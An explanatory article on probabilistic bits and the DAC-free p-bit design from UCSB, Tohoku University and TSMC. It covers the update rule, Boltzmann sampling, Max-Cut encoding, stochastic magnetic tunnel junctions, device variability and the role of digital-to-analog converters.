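# Probabilistic bits without analog converters: the US and Japanese design for lower-power AI chips

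## What was announced, and what is a probabilistic bit?

A probabilistic bit, or p-bit, is a circuit element whose output flips at random between 0 and 1, with odds that depend on its input. With a neutral input it spends about half its time at each value, and a strong positive input keeps it at 1 nearly always. Engineers connect p-bits so that the output of each one shifts the odds of others. A machine made of many connected p-bits is a probabilistic computer, or p-computer. It works by sampling: the network wanders through combinations of 0s and 1s, and if the connections suit the problem, good answers come up more often than bad ones. The main uses are optimization, which means finding the best of a very large number of combinations, and inference, which here means estimating the likely causes of something observed. (AI companies also use "inference" for running a trained model, which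 is a different thing.)

Most p-bits take a voltage as input, but the computer around them works in binary numbers, so they need a digital-to-analog converter (DAC), a circuit that turns a binary number into a voltage. In San Francisco in December 2025, at an annual engineering conference called the International Electron Devices Meeting (IEDM), researchers from the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB) and Tohoku University in Japan, working with the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, presented a p-bit that needs no DAC. Their paper, "DAC-Free p-bits: Asynchronous Self-Coloring and On-Chip Annealing", has Kemal Selcuk as its first author and 15 co-authors.

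### The announcement and its coverage

The public claims come mostly from a press release, Tohoku University's *New Fully Digital Design Paves the Way for Scalable Probabilistic Computing* (2025), dated December 10. According to the release, a magnetic device in each p-bit produces a stream of random bits, half of them 0 and half 1. A simple digital circuit then combines these bits with controlled timing, which designers can adjust to shift the output smoothly from mostly 0s to mostly 1s. The same circuit can compensate for unavoidable manufacturing differences between the magnetic devices.

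The researchers also make two claims about whole networks of p-bits. First, many p-bits can work in parallel without a central controller because their own timing keeps them from interfering with one another, which the researchers call self-coloring. Second, an operator can anneal the network, or gradually lower its randomness so that it settles into a good solution, by changing timing settings instead of rewriting all the stored parameters. The group illustrated this with a 512-variable test problem. OPUS Lab's *Kemal’s IEDM paper on DAC-free digital p-bits has been accepted!* (2025), a short notice the Santa Barbara laboratory had posted in October, stressed the same two points. Tohoku University added that the design needs "far less area and power than alternatives", but gave no figure for either.

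Within a week, the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering included the paper in its December 16 roundup, *Research Bits*. Live Science brought it to a wider public with *Tapping into new 'probabilistic computing' paradigm*, promising in the headline AI chips that use much less power. Live Science's *All content archive* (2026) lists the article under January 16, 2026.

The Live Science article opens with the misleading claim that the scientists "have used a new type of component" in AI chips. The group had measured p-bit circuits and shown results on a test problem, but nobody had put the component into an AI chip. The article later reports that the expense of DACs has so far kept p-bits out of commercial AI hardware, and that the team had published no benchmarks against conventional designs. The basic component was still being reported as new five months later, when the Russian technology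 publisher Открытые системы wrote in *Спинтронные p-компьютеры становятся реальностью* (2026) that Tohoku and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology had built and tested what it called the first silicon p-bit based on magnetism.

### The update rule

The mathematics is easier if the two values of a p-bit are −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1. The product of two outputs is then +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. Write s for the output of a p-bit and I for its input. At each update, the p-bit takes the value +1 with probability

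P(s = +1) = (1 + tanh I) / 2

and otherwise takes the value −1. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 for large negative inputs, through 0, to +1 for large positive ones. An input of 0 therefore gives even odds. An input of 0.5 gives +1 in 73.1% of updates, an input of 1 in 88.1%, and an input of 2 in 98.2%. Negative inputs mirror these numbers, so that an input of −1 gives +1 only 11.9% of the time.

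Camsari, Faria and colleagues (2017) expressed the same rule as a procedure in *Stochastic p-bits for Invertible Logic*. The p-bit draws a random number uniformly from the range between −1 and +1, adds tanh I, and outputs only the sign of the result. The sum is positive whenever the random number exceeds −tanh I, which happens with probability (1 + tanh I)/2. A random number generator alone has fixed odds, so a p-bit also needs a way for its input to shift the random numbers.

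The input is what connects a p-bit to the rest of the network. For p-bit number i it is

Iᵢ = β (hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ)

Here hᵢ is the bias of p-bit i, a constant push toward +1 or −1. Jᵢⱼ is the coupling, or weight, between p-bits i and j. A positive coupling makes the two more likely to agree, a negative one makes them more likely to disagree, and a coupling of zero means they are not connected. The sum runs over all the neighbors of p-bit i and uses their current values.

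The factor β multiplies every p-bit's input, so it controls how random the whole network is. It acts as an inverse temperature. When β is zero, the temperature is infinite, every input vanishes, and each p-bit takes either of its two values with equal probability. When β is large, the temperature is low, and each p-bit almost always takes the value that its bias and neighbors favor. This "effective temperature" is a setting of the machine and is unrelated to the chip's physical temperature.

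Camsari and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that the two equations are essentially those of the Boltzmann machine, a neural network that Geoffrey Hinton and his collaborators introduced in the 1980s. Machine learning researchers know the first equation as a binary stochastic neuron. People usually run Boltzmann machines as software on ordinary processors. The p-bit proposal was to have a small piece of hardware do the work directly.

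### Energy, probability and Gibbs sampling

To see what such a network computes, it helps to give each configuration (each complete list of +1s and −1s) a number called its energy:

E = −Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ − Σ hᵢ sᵢ

The first sum counts each connected pair once. A pair lowers the energy if it follows its coupling and raises it if it doesn't, and the biases work the same way. This is called the Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets, in which each atom's magnetic moment, or spin, can point up or down and influences the spins nearby.

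If the couplings are symmetric, so that i affects j exactly as much as j affects i, and the p-bits update one at a time, the network ends up visiting each configuration with a known probability:

P(s) = exp(−βE) / Z

This is the Boltzmann distribution. Lower-energy configurations are more likely, and they dominate more as the network gets colder. Dividing by Z, the sum of exp(−βE) over all configurations, makes the probabilities add up to 1. No computer could calculate Z by brute force for a large network, because even 512 p-bits have about 10¹⁵⁴ configurations.

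Updating a p-bit does not require computing Z. If every p-bit except number i is held fixed, the only terms of the energy that can change are −sᵢ (hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ), so moving sᵢ from −1 to +1 lowers the energy by twice the sum in the brackets. Under the Boltzmann distribution, +1 is then exp(2Iᵢ) times as likely as −1, and Z cancels out of this ratio. The probability of +1 is therefore 1/(1 + exp(−2Iᵢ)), which equals (1 + tanh Iᵢ)/2. The update rule thus gives a p-bit each value with exactly its Boltzmann probability, given the current values of its neighbors.

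Statisticians have long drawn samples this way on ordinary computers, updating one variable at a time given the others, a method called Gibbs sampling. It has a formal guarantee of convergence and can sample from a prescribed distribution. Many other machines built to minimize an Ising energy rely on the natural dynamics of lasers or oscillators. *Probabilistic Algorithms for Ising Machines from Optimization to Generative AI*, a review from the Santa Barbara group (Delacour, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), reports that many of these physics-based approaches have neither property. But the guarantee for Gibbs sampling depends on the updates happening in turn. In their 2017 simulations, Camsari and colleagues found that the order of updates made no difference, while updating all the p-bits in parallel gave incorrect results. Researchers are therefore interested in a circuit that keeps p-bits from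 updating at the same time without needing a central schedule.

Two p-bits are enough to check the formulas. Let the coupling between them be 1, the biases 0 and β = 1. Of the pair's four configurations, the two in which the p-bits agree have energy −1 and the two in which they disagree have energy +1. The Boltzmann weights are e¹ ≈ 2.718 for each agreeing configuration and e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368 for each disagreeing one, and the four weights sum to Z ≈ 6.172. Each agreeing configuration therefore has a probability of 44.0% and each disagreeing one 6.0%, so the p-bits agree 88.1% of the time. The update rule gives the same figure. If the second p-bit is at +1, the first has an input of 1 and takes the value +1 with probability 88.1%.

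Each of the two p-bits, on its own, still behaves like a fair coin. The network's information is entirely in the correlation between them. Raising β to 2 lifts the agreement to 98.2%, and reversing the sign of the coupling at β = 1 lowers it to 11.9%.

### Turning a problem into couplings

To solve a problem on a p-computer, someone chooses couplings and biases so that the lowest-energy configurations are the answers. The standard example is Max-Cut, which starts with a set of points and lines (edges) between some of them. The task is to divide the points into two groups so that as many edges as possible cross from one group to the other. Each point has a p-bit whose sign shows which group the point belongs to. The coupling is −1 for every edge and 0 everywhere else, and there are no biases. An edge that crosses between the groups contributes −1 to the energy and an edge inside a group contributes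 +1. The energy therefore equals the total number of edges minus twice the number that cross, so it is lowest when the most edges cross.

Take a square with corners A, B, C and D in order, and add the diagonal from A to C. That makes five edges, and there are eight ways to divide the corners. The best one puts A and C in one group and B and D in the other, which cuts all four sides and leaves only the diagonal uncut. The Boltzmann distribution gives the share of time that a network of four p-bits would spend on each kind of division:

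| Edges cut | Divisions of this kind | Energy | Share at β = 0 | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (the best cut) | 1 | −3 | 12.5% | 63.4% | 93.1% |
| 3 | 4 | −1 | 50% | 34.3% | 6.8% |
| 2 | 2 | +1 | 25% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 1 | +5 | 12.5% | 0.02% | under 0.01% |

Operators start a large network hot and cool it slowly, because one run cold from the start tends to get stuck in a configuration that no single flip can improve but that is far from the best. Starting cold would do little harm in a network as small as this one.

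The same recipe works when some edges matter more than others, with each coupling set to minus the weight of its edge. *Intrinsic Annealing in a Hybrid Memristor-Magnetic Tunnel Junction* (2025) describes a prototype, built with the same general type of magnetic device, that consistently found the best solution to a weighted Max-Cut problem with 24 points. That problem is small enough for an ordinary computer to check all of the roughly 8.4 million ways to divide the points.

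Other problems are harder to encode in p-bits. In the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities, each p-bit has to represent a statement such as "city 4 comes third", so N cities need N² p-bits, or 100 for ten cities. Most configurations are not valid tours, because they list a city twice or leave one out. The usual remedy is to add an energy penalty for each violation, but Delacour and colleagues note that if the penalty is too weak, the lowest-energy configuration may still break the rules, and if it is too strong, the network gets trapped.

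A logic gate is a good small example of inference. An AND gate has two inputs, A and B, and an output C that is 1 only when both inputs are 1. Camsari and colleagues represented it with three p-bits, using a coupling of −1 between A and B, couplings of +2 between each input and C, biases of +1 on A and B, and a bias of −2 on C. With 0 written as −1, the four correct rows of the gate's truth table all have energy −3. Three of the incorrect rows have energy +1, and the fourth, in which both inputs are 0 and the output is 1, has energy +9. Running freely at β = 1, the network spends 98.6% of its time on correct rows.

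An ordinary AND gate runs only from inputs to output, but one made of p-bits can also run backward, from a known output to the inputs that could have produced it. A strong bias can hold, or "clamp", the output C at 0 while the inputs A and B keep fluctuating. In the 2017 circuit simulations, A and B then moved among the three combinations that produce 0 (both 0, or only one of them 1) and spent roughly equal time on each. With C clamped at 1, they spent most of their time with both inputs at 1.

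This is a small example of probabilistic reasoning. Before the observation, the chance that A is 1 is one half. Once the output is known to be 0, A is 1 in only one of three equally likely cases, so the chance falls to one third. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, but instead of calculating it, one can measure how often A's p-bit is at 1. Realistic problems have more variables and uneven odds. *Stochastic Spin-Orbit Torque Devices as Elements for Bayesian Inference* uses the textbook example of wet grass, where either rain or a sprinkler could be the cause and clouds affect the chance of both. Networks like this often have one-way links, because clouds cause rain but not the reverse. Delacour and colleagues note that such a network has no simple energy function, and its p-bits have to update in a set sequence.

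### Bits, qubits and the first machines

*p-Bits for Probabilistic Spin Logic* (Camsari, Sutton and Datta, 2019) places the p-bit between the bit and the qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer. A bit is either 0 or 1, and engineers design it to be stable. A qubit is in a delicate superposition of 0 and 1 and typically needs temperatures near absolute zero. A p-bit is entirely classical. It is either 0 or 1 at any instant but switches often between them, and it works at room temperature.

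The comparison with qubits goes back to Richard Feynman. In the lecture where he proposed the quantum computer, he first described a probabilistic computer that reproduces the frequencies of random events in nature. p-bits overlap with qubits in their uses, mainly in optimization and sampling, and can emulate one important family of quantum models, but they cannot replace qubits in general. *Technical Review of spin-based computing* (Kurebayashi, Finocchio and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the sign problem. Simulating a general quantum circuit by sampling involves positive and negative contributions that nearly cancel, so the number of samples needed can become impractically large. Selcuk and Camsari, who co-wrote the DAC-free paper, also worked on that review, as did Shunsuke Fukami of Tohoku, so the technology's own developers acknowledge this limit.

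The hardware proposals began in 2016, when Behin-Aein, Diep and Datta described a transistor-like device for probabilistic networks in *A building block for hardware belief networks* and simulated two small examples. In 2017, Camsari and colleagues, then at Purdue University, developed the p-bit as a general building block. In their simulations, hundreds of p-bits formed an adder for 32-bit numbers that picked the correct sum out of about eight billion possibilities. A small multiplier, run backwards from its output, found the factors of a number, just as the AND gate finds its inputs.

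The first well-known experiment also involved factoring. In 2019 a team from Tohoku and Purdue connected eight p-bits made from modified magnetic memory devices and factored 35, 161 and 945. *Emerging spintronics phenomena and applications* (2020) explains the case of 35, which took four p-bits. If both factors are odd and have at most three binary digits, the last digit of each is 1, and two p-bits per factor can represent the other digits. Each factor can then be 1, 3, 5 or 7. A suitable quantity to minimize is the square of the difference between the product and 35, which is zero for 5 × 7, 100 for 5 × 5 and 196 for 7 × 7. In the experiment, the p-bits spent most of their time on the right pair and occasionally landed on others, such as 5 and 5.

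The arithmetic was trivial. Eight p-bits have 256 configurations, and Purdue University acknowledged in *‘Poor man’s qubit’ can solve quantum problems without going quantum* that ordinary computers can easily do such calculations. The experiment mattered because real, noisy magnetic devices followed the mathematics closely enough to be used for computing. Tohoku University named Fukami, Camsari and Hideo Ohno among the team, and all three co-wrote the DAC-free paper.

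The eight p-bits had no direct wiring between them. Kurebayashi and colleagues describe how a microcontroller, a small ordinary computer, read their outputs and calculated the next input for each. These inputs were numbers, but the 2019 p-bits responded to voltages, so every input had to pass through a digital-to-analog converter (DAC). This is a minor nuisance for eight p-bits, but a chip with many thousands of them would need a comparable number of converters. The DAC-free design is meant to eliminate those converters.

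## Where does the randomness come from?

The DAC-free design gets its raw randomness from a stochastic magnetic tunnel junction (sMTJ), a nanoscale magnetic device. Heat makes the device's electrical resistance switch at random between two values. Tohoku and Purdue used the same general kind of device to factor numbers in 2019, but the DAC-free design changes how the circuit sets a p-bit's odds.

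### A memory cell that forgets

A magnetic tunnel junction has two thin magnetic layers separated by an insulating film, usually magnesium oxide about one nanometer thick. An insulator normally blocks current, but electrons can cross one this thin by quantum tunneling. Most of the electrons that carry current in a magnetized layer have the same spin direction, and more states are available to them in the other layer if it is magnetized in the same direction. The junction's resistance is therefore low when the two magnetizations are parallel and high when they point in opposite directions (antiparallel). Maruszewski, Duffee and colleagues (2026), in *Magnetic Tunnel Junctions for Timekeeping in Intermittent Computing Systems*, measured 21 junctions and found resistances of about 53 kilohms in the parallel state and 118 kilohms in the antiparallel state.

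In the usual design, one layer (the reference layer) has a fixed magnetization, while the magnetization of the other (the free layer) can point either way. A circuit passes a small current through the junction and reads the voltage. One voltage level counts as 0 and the other as 1.

The free layer's magnetization can point in two directions, separated by an energy barrier, like two valleys with a hill between them. Heat constantly jostles the magnetization and occasionally pushes it over the barrier. Magnetic memory chips use a high barrier so that a stored bit lasts for years, while an sMTJ's barrier is low enough that heat flips it all the time.

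The Néel-Arrhenius law gives the average time that a junction stays in one state before flipping, known as its dwell time:

t = t₀ exp(E / kT)

Here E is the energy barrier, T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, so kT is the typical energy of thermal motion. The prefactor t₀ is loosely the time between attempts to cross the barrier. Engineers commonly assume it is about 1 nanosecond, and the table uses that value. Its last two columns show what happens if the barrier is 10% higher than intended.

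| Barrier | Average dwell time | With a barrier 10% higher | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kT | 148 nanoseconds | 245 nanoseconds | 1.6-fold |
| 10 kT | 22 microseconds | 60 microseconds | 2.7-fold |
| 14 kT | 1.2 milliseconds | 4.9 milliseconds | 4.1-fold |
| 20 kT | 0.5 seconds | 3.6 seconds | 7.4-fold |
| 40 kT | 7.5 years | about 400 years | 55-fold |

These are averages. Individual stays follow an exponential distribution, so a junction that has just flipped is as likely to flip in the next instant as one that has not flipped for a long time.

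The assumed value of t₀ can be badly wrong. Soumah, Desplat and colleagues (2024), in *Nanosecond stochastic operation in perpendicular superparamagnetic tunnel junctions*, measured junctions 50 nanometers wide and found that calculations with t₀ = 1 nanosecond gave dwell times that were off by a factor of more than a million. Their simulations suggested a t₀ of femtoseconds to picoseconds. In the simulations, a boundary between "up" and "down" regions swept across the disk, whereas the simple picture assumes that the whole free layer turns over as one magnet. That boundary can take many slightly different forms at the top of the barrier, which gives the magnet many more ways across. Because t₀ also shrank as the barrier rose, a given error in the barrier would change the dwell time in such devices by less than the table suggests.

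### Why junctions made alike behave differently

By the Néel-Arrhenius law, a junction's dwell time grows exponentially with its energy barrier, so small manufacturing differences cause large differences in speed. When Maruszewski and colleagues tuned their 21 junctions for a dwell time of about 25 milliseconds, the barriers averaged 17.0 kT with a standard deviation of 1.17 kT, or 7%. At that spread, a junction one standard deviation above the average is about ten times slower than a junction one standard deviation below it.

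A memory chip can live with this more easily, because its designers need every barrier to exceed some minimum and it does no harm if a bit lasts 400 years instead of 40. A p-bit's timescale can be wrong in either direction. Suppose that a circuit reads a balanced junction, one that favors neither state, at intervals of w. The chance of finding it in the same state as last time is (1 + exp(−2w/t))/2. With a 10 kT barrier and a reading every 66 microseconds, that chance is 50.1%, practically a fresh coin toss. If the barrier is 12 kT, it rises to 72%, and successive bits are no longer independent. (The time over which the signal forgets its earlier state is the relaxation time. In a balanced junction it is half the dwell time, though many papers use the term for the dwell time itself.)

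The barrier depends on the volume of the free layer and on how strongly its material and shape favor one axis, so any variation in diameter, thickness or outline changes it. Mechanical strain is another likely cause of variation. In *Superparamagnetic and Stochastic-Write Magnetic Tunnel Junctions for High-Speed True Random Number Generation*, a review from IBM and New York University, Sun, Safranski and colleagues (2025) call it the most likely cause in the fastest type of junction. Chip processing leaves stress in the layers, which makes the magnetization of the usual alloys favor one direction. For a disk 35 nanometers wide and 2 nanometers thick, they estimate that a modest stress creates an unwanted barrier of about 1.4 kT. Its size and direction vary between junctions on the same wafer, and even on the same chip. They want the effect reduced roughly tenfold before anyone builds these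 junctions into large circuits.

The known challenges Live Science mentioned for magnetic tunnel junctions, "thermal stability and reliability while controlling switching current", describe memory better than they describe sMTJs. In memory, a barrier high enough to preserve data also takes more current to overcome when the chip writes new data. An sMTJ is thermally unstable on purpose, and no circuit has to write to it. The main difficulty is making that instability uniform across many devices and predictable when conditions change. The DAC-free circuit is meant to correct some of the variation through its timing, which reduces the demands on the junctions but doesn't remove them.

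Researchers also simulate how much variation a network can tolerate. *GPU-accelerated simulated annealing based on p-bits with real-world device-variability modeling* (2026) gives each simulated p-bit its own switching speed and draws the device parameters from normal distributions. Real speeds may be more skewed. Dwell time grows exponentially with barrier height, so if the barriers are normally distributed, the distribution of dwell times has a long tail of very slow devices.

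### How fast they flip

The junctions in the 2019 factoring experiment had perpendicular magnetization, pointing into or out of the film, and took milliseconds to flip. Junctions with magnetization in the plane of the film can be much faster. If the free layer is a perfect circle, its magnetization has no preferred in-plane direction and no barrier to cross. Heat tilts the magnetization slightly out of the plane, which creates a strong internal magnetic field, and the magnetization swings around that field at a speed that varies with the tilt. The resistance therefore fluctuates continuously, and a circuit turns it into bits by comparing it with a threshold. For the 35-nanometer disk, Sun and colleagues' formula implies a relaxation time of about 0.3 nanoseconds.

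Measurements have come within about a factor of ten of that. In *Demonstration of nanosecond operation in stochastic magnetic tunnel junctions* (2020), an IBM team estimated that the signal became uncorrelated with its earlier values in roughly 2 to 5 nanoseconds. Sun and colleagues describe a later 35-nanometer junction that produced about half a billion bits per second and passed a standard set of randomness tests from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Combining two such streams with an XOR operation, which outputs 1 only when the two bits differ, gave more than a billion bits per second that also passed. These were single devices connected to laboratory test lines, which draw enough current to alter the fluctuations, so the same junction might behave differently when connected to transistors on a chip.

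Perpendicular junctions are easier to shrink and closer to what chip factories already make, but it is less clear how fast they can be. Sun and colleagues argue that the relaxation time of perpendicular junctions made with the usual materials cannot practically fall below a fraction of a microsecond, because there is a limit to how small the free layer can be made. Soumah and colleagues measured average dwell times of 8 and 9 nanoseconds for the two states of a perpendicular junction. To get these short times, they applied a magnetic field of 40 millitesla and put 675 millivolts across the circuit. A second junction of the same design, with almost no voltage on it, had dwell times of up to about 100 microseconds.

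Ordinary batches of junctions are often much slower than the fastest on record. Kinoshita, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Size dependence of the properties of synthetic-antiferromagnet-based stochastic magnetic tunnel junctions*, found that relaxation times fell from seconds to a few tens of microseconds as they made the junctions smaller. Yoon, Caçoilo and colleagues (2026), in *CMOS-integrated superparamagnetic tunnel junction-based p-bit*, reported that most of the junctions Tohoku and NIST put on a silicon chip had dwell times of milliseconds. The range from milliseconds to nanoseconds is a factor of a million, so any speed estimate for a p-computer depends heavily on the choice of junctions.

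Increasing the free layer's magnetic damping, a kind of internal friction, can also speed up a junction. In Jia and Wang's simulations (*High-Frequency Switching in Superparamagnetic Magnetic Tunnel Junctions by Enhancing Damping*, 2026), more damping made a junction flip more often but also made it harder to steer with a current. That drawback should matter less in a p-bit that uses its junction only as a fair coin.

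### Voltage, magnetic fields and temperature

Reading a junction disturbs it slightly. The read current carries electron spins into the free layer, where they twist its magnetization toward one of the two states, an effect called spin-transfer torque. The current also heats the junction. *Nanosecond True Random Number Generation with Superparamagnetic Tunnel Junctions* (2023) separates the two effects by multiplying the dwell times of the two states. The torque lengthens one dwell time and shortens the other, leaving their product unchanged, so a change in the product indicates heating.

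One remedy is to drop the fixed reference layer and let both magnetic layers fluctuate. The torque then pushes one layer toward the parallel state and the other toward the antiparallel state, and the two effects nearly cancel if the layers match. Ota, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Voltage-insensitive stochastic magnetic tunnel junctions with double free layers*, built such junctions at Tohoku. At 400 millivolts, the ratio of the two states' dwell times shifted by 33% in a conventional junction but by only 1% in one with two equally thick free layers. When the thicknesses differed by a nanometer, the shift was 50%, so the remedy depends on controlling layer thickness precisely.

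As a side effect, two free magnets this close together influence each other and tend to point in opposite directions. Ota and colleagues needed an external field of about 25 millitesla to restore even odds. Simulations in the original proposal, *Double Free-Layer Magnetic Tunnel Junctions for Probabilistic Bits* (2020), had already shown that junctions wider than about 60 to 100 nanometers mostly stay near the high-resistance state.

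External magnetic fields and stray fields from a junction's own reference layer can also bias the odds. In most of the junctions that Yoon and colleagues made, the stray field shifted the random switching to negative currents. Their p-bit circuit could not supply those currents, so they applied an external field to shift the switching back. They expect a better-designed reference layer to solve this.

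A more general defense is a synthetic antiferromagnet, a pair of magnetic layers separated by a very thin ruthenium spacer that makes them point in opposite directions. Their magnetic moments almost cancel, so an outside field has little effect on them. Kinoshita and colleagues used such a pair as the free layer and estimated that junctions narrower than 80 nanometers would work steadily in fields of up to about 10 millitesla, more than they would normally encounter. These junctions also tolerated voltage well. They estimated that 50 millivolts of power-supply noise would change the odds by about 1.3%, but would completely overwhelm an older perpendicular junction.

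In *Double-Free-Layer Stochastic Magnetic Tunnel Junctions with Synthetic Antiferromagnets*, Selcuk, Kanai and colleagues (2023) proposed combining the two remedies by making each of the two free layers a synthetic antiferromagnet. In their simulations, the layers fluctuated almost independently at diameters of up to about 100 nanometers with no external field, provided the magnetic films were only 1 to 2 nanometers thick. They projected about 3.3 billion fluctuations per second for each p-bit, based on a model rather than a fabricated device.

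Temperature is harder to design around, since heat drives the switching. If a junction has a 10 kT barrier at 27 °C and the chip warms to 87 °C, the law predicts its dwell time will fall from 22 microseconds to about 4, even if the barrier does not change. Circular in-plane junctions should be much less sensitive to temperature. Their relaxation time varies with the inverse square root of the absolute temperature, so the same warming would shorten it by about 9%.

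### Other sources of randomness

A stable memory junction can also produce random bits if a circuit sends it write pulses that are too weak or too short to flip it reliably. In *Tunable Random Telegraph Noise in Stable Perpendicular Magnetic Tunnel Junctions* (2025), Sidi El Valli, Tsao and colleagues applied pairs of one-nanosecond pulses, one pushing toward each state, and read the result. By changing the pulse voltage, they could set the average time the junction stayed in one state from 29 nanoseconds to 2.3 microseconds. In *Magnetic tunnel junction as a real-time entropy source* (2025), a programmable chip repeated a cycle of reset, check and random write about 10.6 million times a second.

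These junctions are attractive because chipmakers already produce them for memory, and their high barrier makes them less sensitive to temperature and small differences in shape. But they need more energy to flip. Sidi El Valli and colleagues put it at about 0.8 picojoules per switch, about 400 times the figure they cite for an sMTJ, which heat alone can flip. Sun and colleagues say that the odds can drift over long runs as the junction's resistance changes.

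Avalanche diodes need no magnets. A voltage holds the diode at the edge of electrical breakdown, where a single stray electron can set off a cascade at an unpredictable moment. These diodes can be fast, but they can take up more space than magnetic junctions. Sun and colleagues list a light-sensitive version that produces about a billion bits per second from a cell of 37 by 35 micrometers. A magnetic junction takes up about 0.1 by 0.1 micrometers, not counting the transistors needed to read it.

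Ordinary digital circuits (CMOS) can produce pseudo-random bits, which look random but follow a fixed rule, without using physical noise. A common example is the linear-feedback shift register, a row of one-bit memory cells. At each clock tick, every bit moves one place along, and the XOR of a few chosen cells becomes the new first bit. The same starting bits always give the same sequence, which eventually repeats. With 32 cells, it repeats after at most 4.3 billion steps, or about four seconds at a billion steps per second. Longer registers repeat far less often but need more transistors. Camsari and colleagues judged in 2019 that fully digital p-bits could be more reliable and easier to scale up in the short term, but would need much more area and power than p-bits based on junctions.

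## How does the new circuit set the odds without an analog converter?

In a conventional p-bit, an input voltage sets the odds. In the DAC-free design, the stochastic magnetic tunnel junction (sMTJ) produces 0 and 1 with equal probability, and digital logic sets the odds by delaying and combining its output.

### The conventional p-bit

The usual circuit has an sMTJ and a transistor in series between the power supply and ground. An inverter, a logic gate that outputs 1 for a low voltage and 0 for a high one, reads the voltage at the point where the two connect. Camsari and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that the junction and transistor look just like a cell of the magnetic memory already in some chips, except that the junction's free layer has a low energy barrier.

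The transistor works as an adjustable resistor. Raising the voltage on its control terminal, the gate, lowers its resistance. The transistor and the junction are in series, so they divide the supply voltage in proportion to their resistances, and the voltage at the midpoint depends on both.

Suppose that the junction switches between 53 and 118 kilohms and that the inverter changes its output when the midpoint voltage crosses half the supply voltage. If the transistor, on the ground side, has a resistance of 80 kilohms, the midpoint is at 60% of the supply voltage when the junction's resistance is low, so the inverter outputs 0. When the junction's resistance is high, the midpoint drops to 40% and the inverter outputs 1. The output therefore follows the junction's random switching. If a higher gate voltage brings the transistor below 53 kilohms, the midpoint stays under half the supply voltage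 in both junction states, and the output stays at 1. If the transistor is above 118 kilohms, the output stays at 0.

This mechanism alone gives only three settings: always 0, the junction's own odds, and always 1. Some junctions fluctuate through a continuous range of resistances, so the odds change smoothly as the gate voltage moves the inverter's threshold through that range. In a junction with two distinct states, the current through it smooths the change, because a larger current holds the free layer in one of the states for longer. According to *GPU-accelerated simulated annealing based on p-bits with real-world device-variability modeling*, slow junctions and junctions whose two resistances are too far apart are prone to flat stretches in the output curve.

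Yoon and colleagues measured such a curve on the silicon chip from Tohoku and NIST, which held 150 bare junctions, 240 junctions with a transistor, and 150 complete p-bits. In the junction and transistor pair they tested, the midpoint moved by only about 100 millivolts, so the complete p-bits have an extra stage with an adjustable threshold. This stage also reverses the direction of the curve. When the researchers raised one p-bit's input from 0.5 to 0.8 volts, its average output fell from 1.8 to 0.45 volts along a roughly S-shaped curve. It should have fallen to 0, and they attribute the difference to imperfect transistors.

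### Why each p-bit needs a converter

Most machines calculate each p-bit's weighted sum digitally, but the transistor's gate needs a voltage, so each p-bit needs its own digital-to-analog converter (DAC) or its own channel on one. *250 Magnetic Tunnel Junctions-Based Probabilistic Ising Machine* (2025) describes a machine that has sixteen 16-channel DACs, or 256 channels, for 250 junctions. Another 16-channel DAC provides supply voltages that groups of junctions share. Analog-to-digital converters convert the outputs back to digital form for the programmable chip (FPGA) that calculates the sums.

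A DAC has a switch for each binary digit and some way to make each digit count twice as much as the next. A common type, the R-2R ladder, does this with a chain of resistors of only two values, R and 2R, which halves a digit's contribution at each step. With four digits and a 1-volt reference, the binary number 1011 (11 in decimal) produces 11/16 of a volt. Another type, the current-steering DAC, switches currents of different sizes onto a shared wire.

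A more precise converter needs more area and usually more power because its components have to match more closely. In an 8-bit converter, the leading digit is worth 128 steps of the output. If it is 1% too weak, the output falls when the input goes from 127 to 128. In a 4-bit converter, the leading digit is worth only 8 steps, and the same error is harmless. Designers reduce random mismatch mainly by making components larger, but mismatch shrinks only with the square root of the area. Each extra bit halves the error the converter can tolerate, so it takes about four times the area where matching sets the size. Power tends to rise too, because larger components hold more electric charge. Many converters also draw a steady current even when their input does not change.

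Moving the weighted sum into analog circuitry may still require DACs, to convert the digital couplings. *A CMOS Probabilistic Computing Chip With In-situ hardware Aware Learning* (2025) presents a chip with 440 p-bits made entirely from ordinary transistors. It stores each coupling as an 8-bit number and converts it to a current with a transistor version of the R-2R ladder, chosen because it takes little space. The chip still uses about 1,000 square micrometers per p-bit, including the coupling circuits, for a total of 0.44 square millimeters. *A 64-Spin All-to-All CMOS Ising Machine with Landscape Perturbation* (2026) describes a machine whose current-steering DACs set the strength of the couplings with only 4 bits plus a sign.

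Low precision may be enough for many problems. Onizawa and Hanyu (2026), in *A Unified Performance—Cost Landscape of Parallel p-bit Ising Machines*, simulated p-bit networks on standard Max-Cut problems with 800 to 2,000 points. With converters of up to 12 bits, the best setting cut 95.3% as many edges as the best known solutions. With at most 4 bits, the best setting cut 95.2% as many. They also used each physical p-bit for three variables in turn, which reduces the number of converters by two thirds.

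These savings weaken the case for removing DACs altogether. In the model that Onizawa and Hanyu used, a 12-bit converter takes as many hardware resources as the rest of its p-bit. Going down to 4 bits cuts the combined total by a third, and having no converter would cut it by half. The model is abstract, with no measured areas or powers, and it assumes that a converter's resources rise in proportion to its number of bits. If they rise as steeply as the matching argument suggests, a 4-bit converter needs far fewer resources than a 12-bit one, and removing it saves less than in the model. But every converter has some fixed overhead, which matters more when a chip has many thousands of them.

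### Setting the odds with delays

The new p-bit replaces the DAC with digital parts "such as delay circuits", according to Tohoku University's release, the main freely available description of the circuit. The team used an sMTJ as the source of randomness, though in principle any randomly fluctuating device could work. The release's text has no information on which logic gates combine the sMTJ's random bits.

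OPUS Lab's mention of "tunable delay lines" fits this description. A delay line is typically a chain of logic gates that each pass a signal on after a short wait, and a binary number can select how many gates the signal goes through. The account by Delacour and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the DAC-free paper, fits too. They cite the paper for adjusting a random number generator's "autocorrelation time", or how long its output keeps resembling its own past. They list this among analog implementations, although the release calls the design fully digital. Both labels make sense, since the signals are 0s and 1s but their timing is a physical quantity.

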